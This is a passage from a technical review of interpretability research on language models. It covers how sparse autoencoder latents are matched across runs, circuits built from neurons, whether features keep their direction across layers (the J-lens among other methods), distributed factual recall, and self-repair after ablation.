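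Randomness makes it harder to link latents, but the latents that vanish from one run to the next seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of these unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents fire less often, and removing them still had a much smaller effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions. Many respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. They also lie in a part of the activation space that stays much the same from run to run, which suggests that each SAE picks different axes for the same region. An analyst could therefore link regions instead of single latents, or build the dictionaries from latents that recur across many runs. Gerasimov and colleagues did the latter for one layer, with almost no loss in reconstruction.

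A match by direction can still be wrong. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two latents in perfectly accurate SAEs can have identical decoder vectors and never be active together. They also prove that two such latents can have decoder vectors at right angles and always be active in proportion to each other, as when a feature has turned by 90 degrees. The proof shows only that these cases are possible, and in Gemma 2 2B, Laptev and colleagues found that a high cosine was usually a good sign that two latents fire together.

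Matches between latents can also be lopsided, which a yes-or-no link doesn't show. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues compared two latents from different runs that both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". On texts about families, their method assigned almost 99% of the first latent's activity to the second, but this covered only 55% of the second's activity.

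Matching latents across layers after the dictionaries are trained can remove duplicates and follow features as they drift. But even perfect matching can't recover a feature if each layer writes a part too small for any of the layers' dictionaries to detect, because there are no latents to match.

### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons have no reconstruction error and no random variation between dictionaries, because they are part of the model. In most current language models, a neuron computes

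$$n = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\mathrm{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\mathrm{up}} \cdot x)$$

and adds $n\, w_{\mathrm{out}}$ to the stream, where $x$ is the vector the MLP reads and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The activation $n$ can be positive or negative.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether circuits of neurons need to be larger than circuits of SAE latents. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, and sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones and set all others to their average activation. If $m$ is the difference between the scores of the two verb forms, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

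$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate neuron set to its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone restores the whole preference. About 200 neurons came close to 1, and with those neurons removed, the rest of the model had almost no preference left. SAE circuits of similar size did no better.

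Arora and colleagues think earlier comparisons favoured SAEs for two reasons. Researchers had often measured the coordinates of the MLP's output, which mix all its neurons, and circuits built from these coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neuron activations. Researchers had also estimated effects with a noisier method. Arora and colleagues instead hold the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values on the given prompt, so that a single backward pass estimates each neuron's effect. They then test the resulting circuit on the unmodified model.

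In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons. They picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state.

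The groups span multiple layers. The Texas neurons are in layers 6 and 21, and those for "capital" are in six layers between 3 and 20. Neurons therefore show exactly where each contribution comes from, but the neuron basis doesn't mark the two Texas neurons as parts of one feature, so the researchers made that connection themselves. Arora and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a reasonably complete circuit is still too large to read easily without a principled way of grouping its neurons. They add that a follow-up paper, which automates the whole circuit-tracing process, largely addresses this limitation.

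### Do neurons have one job?

Grouping is much easier if each neuron has a clear meaning. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most do. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped develop the original case for superposition in image models. A central example was a car feature that seemed to be stored across several dog neurons for later layers to read. He now thinks this was a misreading, because no later neuron reads that combination.

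In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. Another 7% of poles have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4%. When a neuron responds to several things, he usually finds that its role grew from one starting point during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job.

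If the estimate is roughly right, it is evidence against the most extreme kind of cross-layer superposition. In the worked version of Bushnaq's network, each neuron responds to any two of about 1,000 inputs, or almost 500,000 pairs, so no short description would fit it. The estimate doesn't rule out a milder kind, in which several layers each have a clear "legal contract" neuron and the feature is the sum of their outputs.

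A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP consists of many small blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

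This cut covered the whole model, so it is relevant to computations that span layers. If the model relied heavily on adding up many faint neuron activations from different layers, removing them all at once should have done more damage. But the 2.9% rise is an average, which could hide serious damage to rare features. A feature that the model divides among strongly active neurons in many layers would also survive the cut.

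Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles what the neuron detects. In a harder test, they removed the neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

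In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine a neuron's output as well as what activates it. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about the password cracker John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron raises the score of the word "John", which links inputs that otherwise seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also studied how models recall facts and tested whether neurons' outputs changed meaning when moved to other layers.

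### A smaller share, but a larger number

The test with 320 neurons used a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same idea to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needs per token to stay within that limit. The table covers the dense models, which have no experts.

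| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed falls as models get larger in all four families. In Gemma 3 it drops from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rises about twentyfold. An analyst who wanted to account for everything on one token would have to examine far more neurons in the largest model.

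These numbers are consistent with Arora and colleagues' circuit of 200 neurons, which only needed to preserve the choice between two verb forms. The 286,000 neurons preserve almost everything the largest Gemma 3 model predicts. Neurons seem practical for studying a narrow question, but a complete account of one token seems to need too many of them to work with easily.

The reply also qualifies the figure of 320 neurons, which excludes the model's shared expert. This expert processes every token alongside the chosen experts, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. Counting its neurons raises the share they kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%, still well below the share needed in the dense Gemma 3 models.

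Experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them, so they have fewer kinds of input to respond to. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has reported this check for the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token's identity.

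### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a theory that fits many of these results. Linsefors expects a well-trained model with little spare capacity to have superposition in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons.

The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, because the neurons of every layer write to it. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference noise, and that the extra computation needed to correct the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

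This is compatible with neurons that respond to several features. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from such neurons, which could also occur in a network with enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

If Linsefors is right, cross-layer superposition is rare, because it requires features to share neurons. Joint construction would still be possible even if each neuron served only one feature. SAEs and crosscoders on the stream would also still be useful, because the neuron basis doesn't separate features that overlap in the stream.

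### Splitting the weights into components

Weights look like an even better unit than neurons because they stay the same on every input and contain everything the model has learned, but they are hard to read directly. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even a perfect list of features would leave spurious connections between them. All features pass through the same narrow stream, so a later feature's input direction partly overlaps with the output directions of many unrelated features. Some large virtual weights therefore connect features that never occur together. Turner and colleagues study these interference weights in a one-layer transformer. A deep model has many more of them because every earlier layer connects directly to every later one.

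Parameter decomposition tries to find the parts of the weights that do belong together. Write all the model's weights as one long list $\theta$. The aim is to find components $P_c$ such that

$$\theta = \sum_c P_c ,$$

with two further conditions. On any one input, a few components should be enough to reproduce the model's output, and each component should be simple, meaning that its matrices read and write only a few directions. A component for legal contracts would then consist of the weights the model needs on contracts and can do without on recipes.

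Only some versions of the method let one component cover several layers. In the first version, which Bushnaq and others published in January 2025, each component has as many entries as $\theta$ and can include weights from any layer. One component could therefore hold the contract neurons of all four layers in the running example, and the researchers recovered computations of this kind in a small artificial network. But a thousand components need a thousand times as much memory as the model.

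Later versions save memory by splitting each weight matrix separately,

$$W^{\ell} = \sum_c u^{\ell}_c \big(v^{\ell}_c\big)^{\top},$$

where each subcomponent reads one direction, $v^\ell_c$, and writes one direction, $u^\ell_c$. Training also produces an estimate of how much each subcomponent matters on each input, and tests the estimate by removing subcomponents that supposedly don't matter. Because a subcomponent belongs to one matrix, it can't cover several layers. If all four MLPs contribute to the contract feature, it needs at least eight subcomponents, one for the input matrix and one for the output matrix of each MLP. Someone has to group them afterwards, as with SAE latents and neurons.

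Linsefors bases her remaining argument on VPD, a recent method of this type from Goodfire. In the language model that Goodfire decomposed, the MLPs had fewer active subcomponents than neurons. If the neurons performed many more computations than their own number, one would expect more subcomponents than neurons. The count is suggestive, but it would also be low if VPD merged computations that usually occur together or missed rare ones.

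Grouping subcomponents by the inputs on which they matter would put the four contract layers together under both amplification and joint construction, because all four matter on contracts in either case. The weights can distinguish the two cases. If layer 3 amplifies the feature, its subcomponent reads the contract direction that layers 1 and 2 have written. If layer 3 builds its own share of the feature, its subcomponent reads the directions for named parties and obligations.

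## Whether a feature keeps one direction from layer to layer

In the running example, the contract feature turned so far in two layers that probes and matching by direction both failed. If real features kept their directions, one dictionary could work for every layer. Measurements since 2023 seem to support both possibilities, that features keep their directions and that they turn, partly because researchers measured different things.

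### Early evidence from lenses

The logit lens works only where a layer already uses the final layer's format. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. Nora Belrose and colleagues reported these failures in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) and attributed them partly to "representational drift".

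They looked for drift in Pythia 12B by comparing covariance matrices. A layer's covariance matrix records how much each pair of coordinates in the residual stream varies together over many tokens. For two layers with matrices $A$ and $B$, the similarity is

$$\frac{\langle A, B\rangle}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert},$$

which is 1 if both layers vary in the same pattern. The more layers lay between two matrices, the less similar they were. Two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4 hid this at first, because their variance is large enough to dominate everything else. Without them the decline was smooth, and the final layer often differed sharply from the ones before it.

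The whole stream therefore changes with depth, but this doesn't show that any one feature changes direction. Suppose an early layer's activations vary along only one axis, and a later layer's activations vary by that same amount along both that axis and a new one. The similarity between the layers is 0.71, even though the old feature has kept its direction.

In a more practical test, Belrose and colleagues took the tuned lens's translator (the learned matrix and offset) for one layer of Pythia 12B and used it at another. Between nearby layers, this usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The reduction was larger where the layers' covariance matrices were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78 between the reduction and the similarity). If every feature turned by 45 degrees at every layer, the translator for layer 10 would be very inaccurate at layer 11, so the drift in this model seems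 to be gradual.

### Crosscoder latents that turn

A crosscoder can follow a single feature across layers because each latent has a separate decoder vector at every layer. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and examined its latents. For many latents, the decoder vectors shrank so gradually on either side of the layer where they were largest that they remained substantial at most or all layers.

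Some latents changed direction across layers about as quickly as they weakened. Others kept a steady direction for as long as they were strong, and some stayed strong through the whole model while their direction changed rapidly. In a random sample of 36 latents, most directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent was strong.

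Two directions can be much more similar than chance and still be far apart. In a stream with 2,000 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore well above chance, but it still means an angle of 78 degrees.

Lindsey and colleagues also suggest that MLPs are a source of the drift. Using the crosscoder that covers both sides of a single MLP, they picked out latents with a sizeable decoder vector on each side and compared the two directions. The directions agreed only weakly on average, and the agreement varied a lot between latents. They infer that MLPs pass on many features without changing their content, but write them in a different direction.

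Because the residual stream is a sum, writing along a different axis doesn't remove the old signal. If a feature has strength 1 along one axis and the MLP adds 0.5 at right angles to it, the combined direction turns by 27 degrees, but any later layer that reads along the old axis still gets a value of 1. This differs from the drift in the running example, where layer 4 had to subtract most of the old signal.

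A latent's decoder can also change direction between layers when the model hasn't rewritten the feature. A crosscoder latent represents whatever is present when it is active. If the model adds a feature for formal language at layer 10, and formal language and contracts nearly always occur together, the contract latent's decoder at that layer will probably include some of the formal-language direction. An analyst would measure drift in the contract feature, even though the model has only added a second feature.

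Shone and Dunlap cite both of these works, and a 2024 paper by Balcells and colleagues, as signs that representations change between layers. Their own evidence to the contrary comes below.

### One dictionary for every layer

A crosscoder gives each latent one activation for all layers, so it can't show at which layers a latent is active on a particular token. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues wanted this information for *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024). They began with a dictionary on the concatenated layers, which resembles a crosscoder, but abandoned it largely because it couldn't provide this.

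Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on the residual stream after every layer. Each layer's vector is a separate example, so 1,000 tokens in a 24-layer model give 24,000 examples. Each latent uses the same encoder and decoder vectors at every layer, so a feature that keeps its direction should activate the same latent at each layer. Since the stream changes little from one layer to the next, they expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on.

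They trained these SAEs mainly on Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and kept the 32 strongest latents for each activation vector. The dictionaries left 8% to 11% of the variance in the Pythia models unexplained, which is comparable to SAEs for single layers. To measure how far a latent $j$ spreads over the layers on a token $t$, they turned its activations into a probability distribution,

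$$P(L=\ell \mid j, t) = \frac{f_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} f_j(x_{t,\ell'})},$$

where $f_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the latent's activation at layer $\ell$. The variance of $L$ is zero if the latent is active at a single layer, and grows as its activity spreads out.

Over 10 million tokens, the average latent's activity spread widely across layers. Its variance was 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents together, and this share broadly rose with model size. On a single token, a latent's variance was only about 1% to 10% of its variance over many tokens. Most latents were therefore active at one layer or a narrow band of layers for a given token, but those layers changed from token to token.

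Two invented latents show what the second figure measures. Over a large set of contracts, each is equally active at layers 2 and 3, so each has a variance of 0.25. The first is active at both layers on every token, so its variance on a single token is also 0.25, or 100% of the total. The second is active only at layer 2 on half the tokens and only at layer 3 on the rest, so its variance on any one token is zero. Real latents in these SAEs are much closer to the second.

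Could drift alone produce the result? It can explain why a latent stays on only briefly. A feature that turns soon points away from the latent that first captured it, and another latent takes over. But the total variance splits into two parts,

$$\mathrm{Var}(L \mid j) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid j,t)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_t\big(\mathbb{E}[L \mid j,t]\big),$$

and the figures imply that 90% to 99% of it comes from the last term, the differences between tokens. If a feature turned by the same angles on every text, its latents would be active at the same layers every time and this term would be zero.

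So something besides a fixed rotation must vary between tokens. The model may detect some contracts at layer 5 and others only at layer 12. Or one latent may serve several features, because the direction for "surname" may have drifted by layer 12 to near where the direction for "contract" was at layer 5. In the second case, drift still causes most of the pattern. Comparing the texts that activate a latent at different layers would help decide between the two explanations.

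Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for drift by passing each layer's activations through the pretrained tuned-lens translator before encoding them, and reversing the translation after decoding. Latents then spread over more layers on single tokens. The spread over many tokens fell to between 37% and 41%, as one would expect if the translation had stopped some latents from representing unrelated features at different layers, but the overall pattern stayed similar. Some of the remaining difference could be drift, because the translators are trained only to match the model's next-token predictions, and this training does little to align features that hardly affect those predictions.

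The growth of the stream may also contribute. Lawson and colleagues found that activation vectors get longer with depth, and they rescale each vector before encoding it. Suppose a feature stays at strength 1 while the stream's length doubles from 10 to 20. After rescaling, the feature is half as strong, so its latent may drop out of the 32 that the SAE keeps and switch off, even though the feature's direction and strength in the model have not changed. Lawson and colleagues list both drift and the increasing size of later updates as possible obstacles for SAEs.

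### How the J-lens works

The evidence on the other side comes from neurons, and Shone and Dunlap read what a neuron writes with the J-lens, short for Jacobian lens. Anthropic introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The idea is to change the stream slightly at one layer and observe how the final layer responds. For small changes the response is proportional to the change, so a matrix of derivatives describes it. The lens averages these matrices over one thousand prompts:

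$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $t$ is the token position of the change and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. To read an activation $h_\ell$, researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual last step with its unembedding matrix $W_U$,

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

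The result is a ranked list of the words that this activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token, the direction at layer $\ell$ that raises that token's score on average.

The logit lens is the J-lens with $J_\ell$ set to the identity matrix. The two agree closely in the last several layers but diverge in earlier ones, where the J-lens often still gives meaningful words. When a model computes intermediate results without writing them out, the tuned lens tends to skip them and show the answer, because it is trained to match the model's final output.

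In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while it copied an unrelated sentence. At one token in that sentence, the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" at early layers, then "nine", and then "seven". The model was representing different things at different layers, rather than one feature whose direction drifted. This is another reason a latent in a multi-layer SAE might be active at only a few layers for a given token.

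The J-lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and it covers only concepts that a single token can name. When *Verbalizable Representations* approximates the activations as sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, the sums account for at most 10% of the variance at any layer.

Attempts to repeat the work on other models have had mixed results. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside researcher reports replicating the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, but suspects that some finer details won't hold across models. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a later method by Blank and colleagues that may partly fix the problems in early layers, where it removed some irrelevant words and revealed some intermediate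 concepts sooner.

### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

An MLP neuron's output vector is part of the model's weights, and the input determines only how much of it the neuron adds and with which sign. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". The vector is fixed, but the rest of the model could respond to it differently at different layers, so that a vector meaning "John" at layer 28 would mean something else at layer 15.

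Shone and Dunlap tested whether a feature keeps the same direction across layers by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. An output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so they concluded that neurons write in an approximately fixed basis. If that holds, an analyst can compare the output vectors of neurons at different layers directly, without first learning a translation between the layers. The meaning may still change at some layers.

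Part of this stability follows from the residual stream. A vector added at layer 15 stays in the sum until the end, and it also changes what the later layers compute. Its direct contribution through the sum is nearly the same from every layer, apart from the final rescaling. This contribution appears in the formula for $J_\ell$ as an identity matrix whenever $t'$ equals $t$. Moving the vector to another layer can therefore change its meaning only through its effect on later computation.

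The direct route seems to carry much of the effect on the current token. In *J-space, open models*, Elie measured how far a small change in the stream reaches in six open models. At most a quarter of the change's immediate effect reached the next token, and at the deepest layers only 3% to 6% did. Elie left most of the experiments to an AI agent and says he is not an expert in the field, so these numbers are best treated as rough.

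The same experiments show how directions can turn without losing their relations to each other. Elie collected the J-lens vectors of 4,096 common tokens at each layer of Qwen3-1.7B and measured how strongly each vector points along every other. The layers fell into an early block, a long middle block and a small block near the output, with similar relations across the layers of each block. This measure can't show whether the middle layers rotate, because rotating all the vectors together leaves it unchanged. Belrose and colleagues' covariance measure does react to rotation, so the two can give different results for the same pair of layers.

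### Do the findings conflict?

Crosscoder decoders, neurons' output vectors and J-lens vectors are different objects, and one can change direction from layer to layer while another keeps the same direction. A two-dimensional residual stream is enough to show this.

Suppose a neuron in layer 10 detects contracts and writes (1, 0) to the residual stream. Layer 11 responds by adding (0, 0.5), which encourages legal phrasing. No later layer changes the stream. At the output, the first coordinate is the score for "contract" and the second the score for "hereby". On contracts, the stream is (1, 0) after layer 10 and (1, 0.5) after layer 11.

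| | After layer 10 | After layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction that a dictionary learns for contracts | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5), a turn of 27° |
| Vector that the neuron writes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| J-lens vector for "contract" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| J-lens vector for "hereby" | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1), a turn of 27° |

Two researchers could describe the same model differently and both be right. One using a crosscoder would report that the feature's direction drifts from layer to layer. Another who moved the neuron's output from layer 10 to layer 11 would find that it still raises "contract" by 1 but no longer raises "hereby" by 0.5, and could fairly say that it keeps roughly the same meaning.

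The findings would conflict if layer 11 replaced the old signal instead of adding to it. If layer 11 subtracted (1, 0) and added (0, 1), and the output read "contract" from the second coordinate, the dictionary direction would turn by 90 degrees. The neuron's vector would still work at layer 10, because layer 11 would convert it, but after layer 11 it would have no effect on the score for "contract", so moving outputs would fail. Shone and Dunlap's result therefore counts against frequent replacement, at least for the directions that neurons write and the J-lens can read. It is compatible with drift by addition, which would also occur if MLPs write along a different axis, as Lindsey and colleagues describe.

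In a space with thousands of dimensions, a vector can turn much further before its meaning changes. *Verbalizable Representations* took vectors for whole concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and split each into a part made of J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part held a median of 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. When the researchers swapped one concept for another using only this part, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders.

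If a layer preserved a 7% part exactly and replaced the other 93% with something at right angles to it, the old and new vectors would have a cosine of 0.07, so anyone matching latents by direction would call them unrelated. The model could still put the concept into words much as before. Researchers could check whether real drift is concentrated in the remainder by splitting a crosscoder's decoder vectors in the same way at each layer.

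Drift may also be concentrated in certain layers. Henry (2026), in *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, tracked 17 concepts, such as negation and sentiment, through 26 models. He reports that a concept's direction rotates while the model is forming it and then settles. He removed each concept either at the layer where it was easiest to separate from its opposite or at the layer where its direction had settled. Removing it at the settled layer did more damage in 304 of 442 combinations of model and concept. In GPT-2 XL, removing negation at the layer where it was easiest to separate left 59% of the original separation, while removing it at the settled layer left 31%.

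A later cut also gives the model fewer layers in which to rebuild what it has lost, so the settled direction may not be the only reason the later cut worked better. In Google's Gemma models, the later cut was better for only 44% of the combinations, and Henry found that these models localise concepts at their last layer of global attention instead.

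## Whether several layers share one computation

Researchers have studied factual recall more closely than almost any other computation that spans layers. To complete "The Colosseum is in the country of", a language model must produce "Italy", and several layers usually affect the result. The layers may work in sequence, each using the result of the one before. A later layer may only amplify an answer that an earlier layer has found. Some layers may be redundant, so that one can supply the answer if another fails. Or each layer may hold part of the answer in neurons that also serve many other facts, which would be cross-layer superposition.

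### From one location to many

Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, seemed to place facts in the middle of the model. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on prompts about well-known subjects such as the Space Needle and saved its activations. They then added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, so that the model no longer gave the right city. In this damaged run they restored a saved activation at one layer and token position and measured how much of the answer's probability came back:

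$$\text{effect} = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise, activation restored}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise}).$$

The effect was large in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, and most of it came from MLPs. Changing the weights of a single middle-layer MLP was enough to make the model state a new "fact".

The residual stream after layer 15 contains everything that layers 1 to 15 wrote, so restoring it can't show which of those layers did the computation. When Meng and colleagues tested the MLPs separately, they restored the outputs of about ten neighbouring layers at once. Their results therefore point to a band of layers rather than a single location. Those layers could be splitting the computation between them, repeating it or doing it in sequence.

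In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that tracing did not show which layer to edit. In GPT-J, the layer where tracing showed the largest effect was often not the best one to edit, and the tracing results explained almost none of the variation in how well the edits worked. The likely reason is that an edit only has to add a suitable vector to the additive stream before later layers read it, and many layers can do that whether or not they normally contribute to the fact.

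A Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda then tried to work out the lookup neuron by neuron on a narrow task, in which Pythia 2.8B names the sport an athlete plays. Early attention heads combine the parts of the athlete's name, and by layer 6 a linear probe can read off the sport. The five MLP layers in between perform the lookup, and the team did not manage to break it down into neurons with clear roles.

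They did test whether the layers work as parallel branches. For each pair of MLP layers, they replaced the earlier layer's contribution to the later layer's input with its average value, and left the earlier layer's output to the rest of the model unchanged. If the five layers worked in parallel, this should have no effect. But performance dropped significantly, especially when the team cut paths starting at layer 2, so at least part of the lookup is sequential. The team considered this only weak evidence against a one-step lookup, and a later layer that just amplified an earlier layer's answer would produce the same drop.

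The final token, where the model has to produce the answer, also receives several contributions. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found distinct mechanisms whose outputs add up. Some attention heads respond mainly to the subject and raise many things connected with the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Others respond to the relation "in the country of" and raise the names of many countries. With invented numbers, the sum works like this:

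| Word | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Neither mechanism alone is enough to pick out "Italy", but their sum is. This is joint construction, because the mechanisms use different information and neither depends on the other's output. Joint construction doesn't by itself imply superposition, since the two mechanisms could use entirely separate components.

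### Many neurons, but related ones

A model's recall of a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable. Shone and Dunlap tested this by switching neurons off and by reading what each one writes. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They describe recall as running through several interpretable paths.

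For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B writes "John", but the automated description of what activates it doesn't mention the name. An analyst who relied on that description would miss the neuron's connection to the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron matters for that fact only when its activation is negative, which reverses the output vector it adds, so the analyst needs both the sign and the output to see what it contributes.

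Like Cammarata's audits, this is evidence against superposition as extreme as in Bushnaq's network of ANDs, but not against milder forms. Some of the match between neurons and facts is also expected, because a late neuron whose removal changes the answer probably promotes that answer, and the J-lens describes neurons by the words they promote.

Having to switch off many neurons to change a model's answer doesn't show that the model keeps spare copies either. Suppose the right answer leads its closest rival by 4 logits (a logit is a word's score before the model turns scores into probabilities), and 40 neurons each add 0.3 to that lead. No single neuron matters much, and an experimenter has to switch off 14 of them before the rival wins. Yet no neuron is a backup for another, because each one supplies its own small part of the lead.

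In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for the smallest sets of layers that an entity's representation has to pass through before the model can produce an attribute, such as the entity's country. They copied activations between runs and narrowed the set step by step. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, these sets often skipped layers, and more than one set could be enough to produce the attribute.

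Both properties can arise without any duplicated work. In the joint-construction version of the contract example, the four layers add 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. Suppose the model needs a strength of at least 0.55 to use the feature. Layers 2 and 3 are then enough, as are layers 1 and 3, which skip a layer, and layers 1, 2 and 4. An experimenter would find three different minimal sets, although no layer repeats another's work. Hochman and colleagues' result shows redundancy only in the sense that the model can lose some layers and still retrieve the fact. It doesn't establish whether the model holds separate copies of the fact. Editing results leave the same question open, because an edit that blocks one route to the fact may leave others open. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide knowledge instead of removing it.

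### Self-repair

The count of 14 neurons depends on the rest of the model behaving as before when some neurons are off, but it often behaves differently. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers from a language model during factual recall and found that another layer compensated. Most removals affected only a few of the later layers. The effect appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so makes backups useful during training.

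Two measurements are needed to see self-repair. A component's direct effect $D$ is what its own output adds to the answer's logit at the end of the stream. Its total effect $T$ is how far the logit falls when researchers remove the component and let the later layers respond. If the later layers restore an amount $R$, then

$$T = D - R .$$

For example, an answer might have a logit of 10.0 in the normal run. Layer 12 contributes 2.0 of this, the layers before it 5.0 and the layers after it 3.0. When a researcher removes layer 12, the later layers contribute 4.2 instead of 3.0.

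| | Earlier layers | Layer 12 | Later layers | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Layer 12 removed | 5.0 | 0 | 4.2 | 9.2 |

The ablation shows an effect of only 0.8 because the later layers have restored 1.2. Someone who ranked layers by ablation would put layer 12 below a layer that contributes 1.0 and triggers no repair. Repair would also make the 40 neurons harder to count. If the model restored 60% of whatever the experimenter removed, removing each neuron would reduce the lead by 0.12 instead of 0.3, and the experimenter would have to remove 34 neurons instead of 14 to change the answer.

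The ratio $T/D$ also helps tell shared computations apart. It is 0.4 for layer 12. For layer 1 in the contract example, it is 5 under amplification (1.0/0.2) and 1 under joint construction (0.2/0.2). But a ratio near 1 doesn't prove joint construction, because one later layer may amplify the signal while another cancels part of it.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the study from whole layers to single attention heads and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. The experimenters replaced a head's output with its output on a different text and looked at the 2% of tokens where that head had the largest direct effect. Self-repair occurred in many later layers of several models, but it was imperfect and noisy, and the amount differed between heads.

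When a component is removed, part of the logit's recovery comes from normalization rather than from any layer reacting. The model divides the residual stream by its overall size before computing the logits, so removing a component can scale up everything that remains. Suppose a component contributes 2.0 to a logit, and removing it leaves 8.0. If the removal also makes the stream 5% smaller, the logit rises to about 8.4, which restores 0.4 of the lost 2.0.

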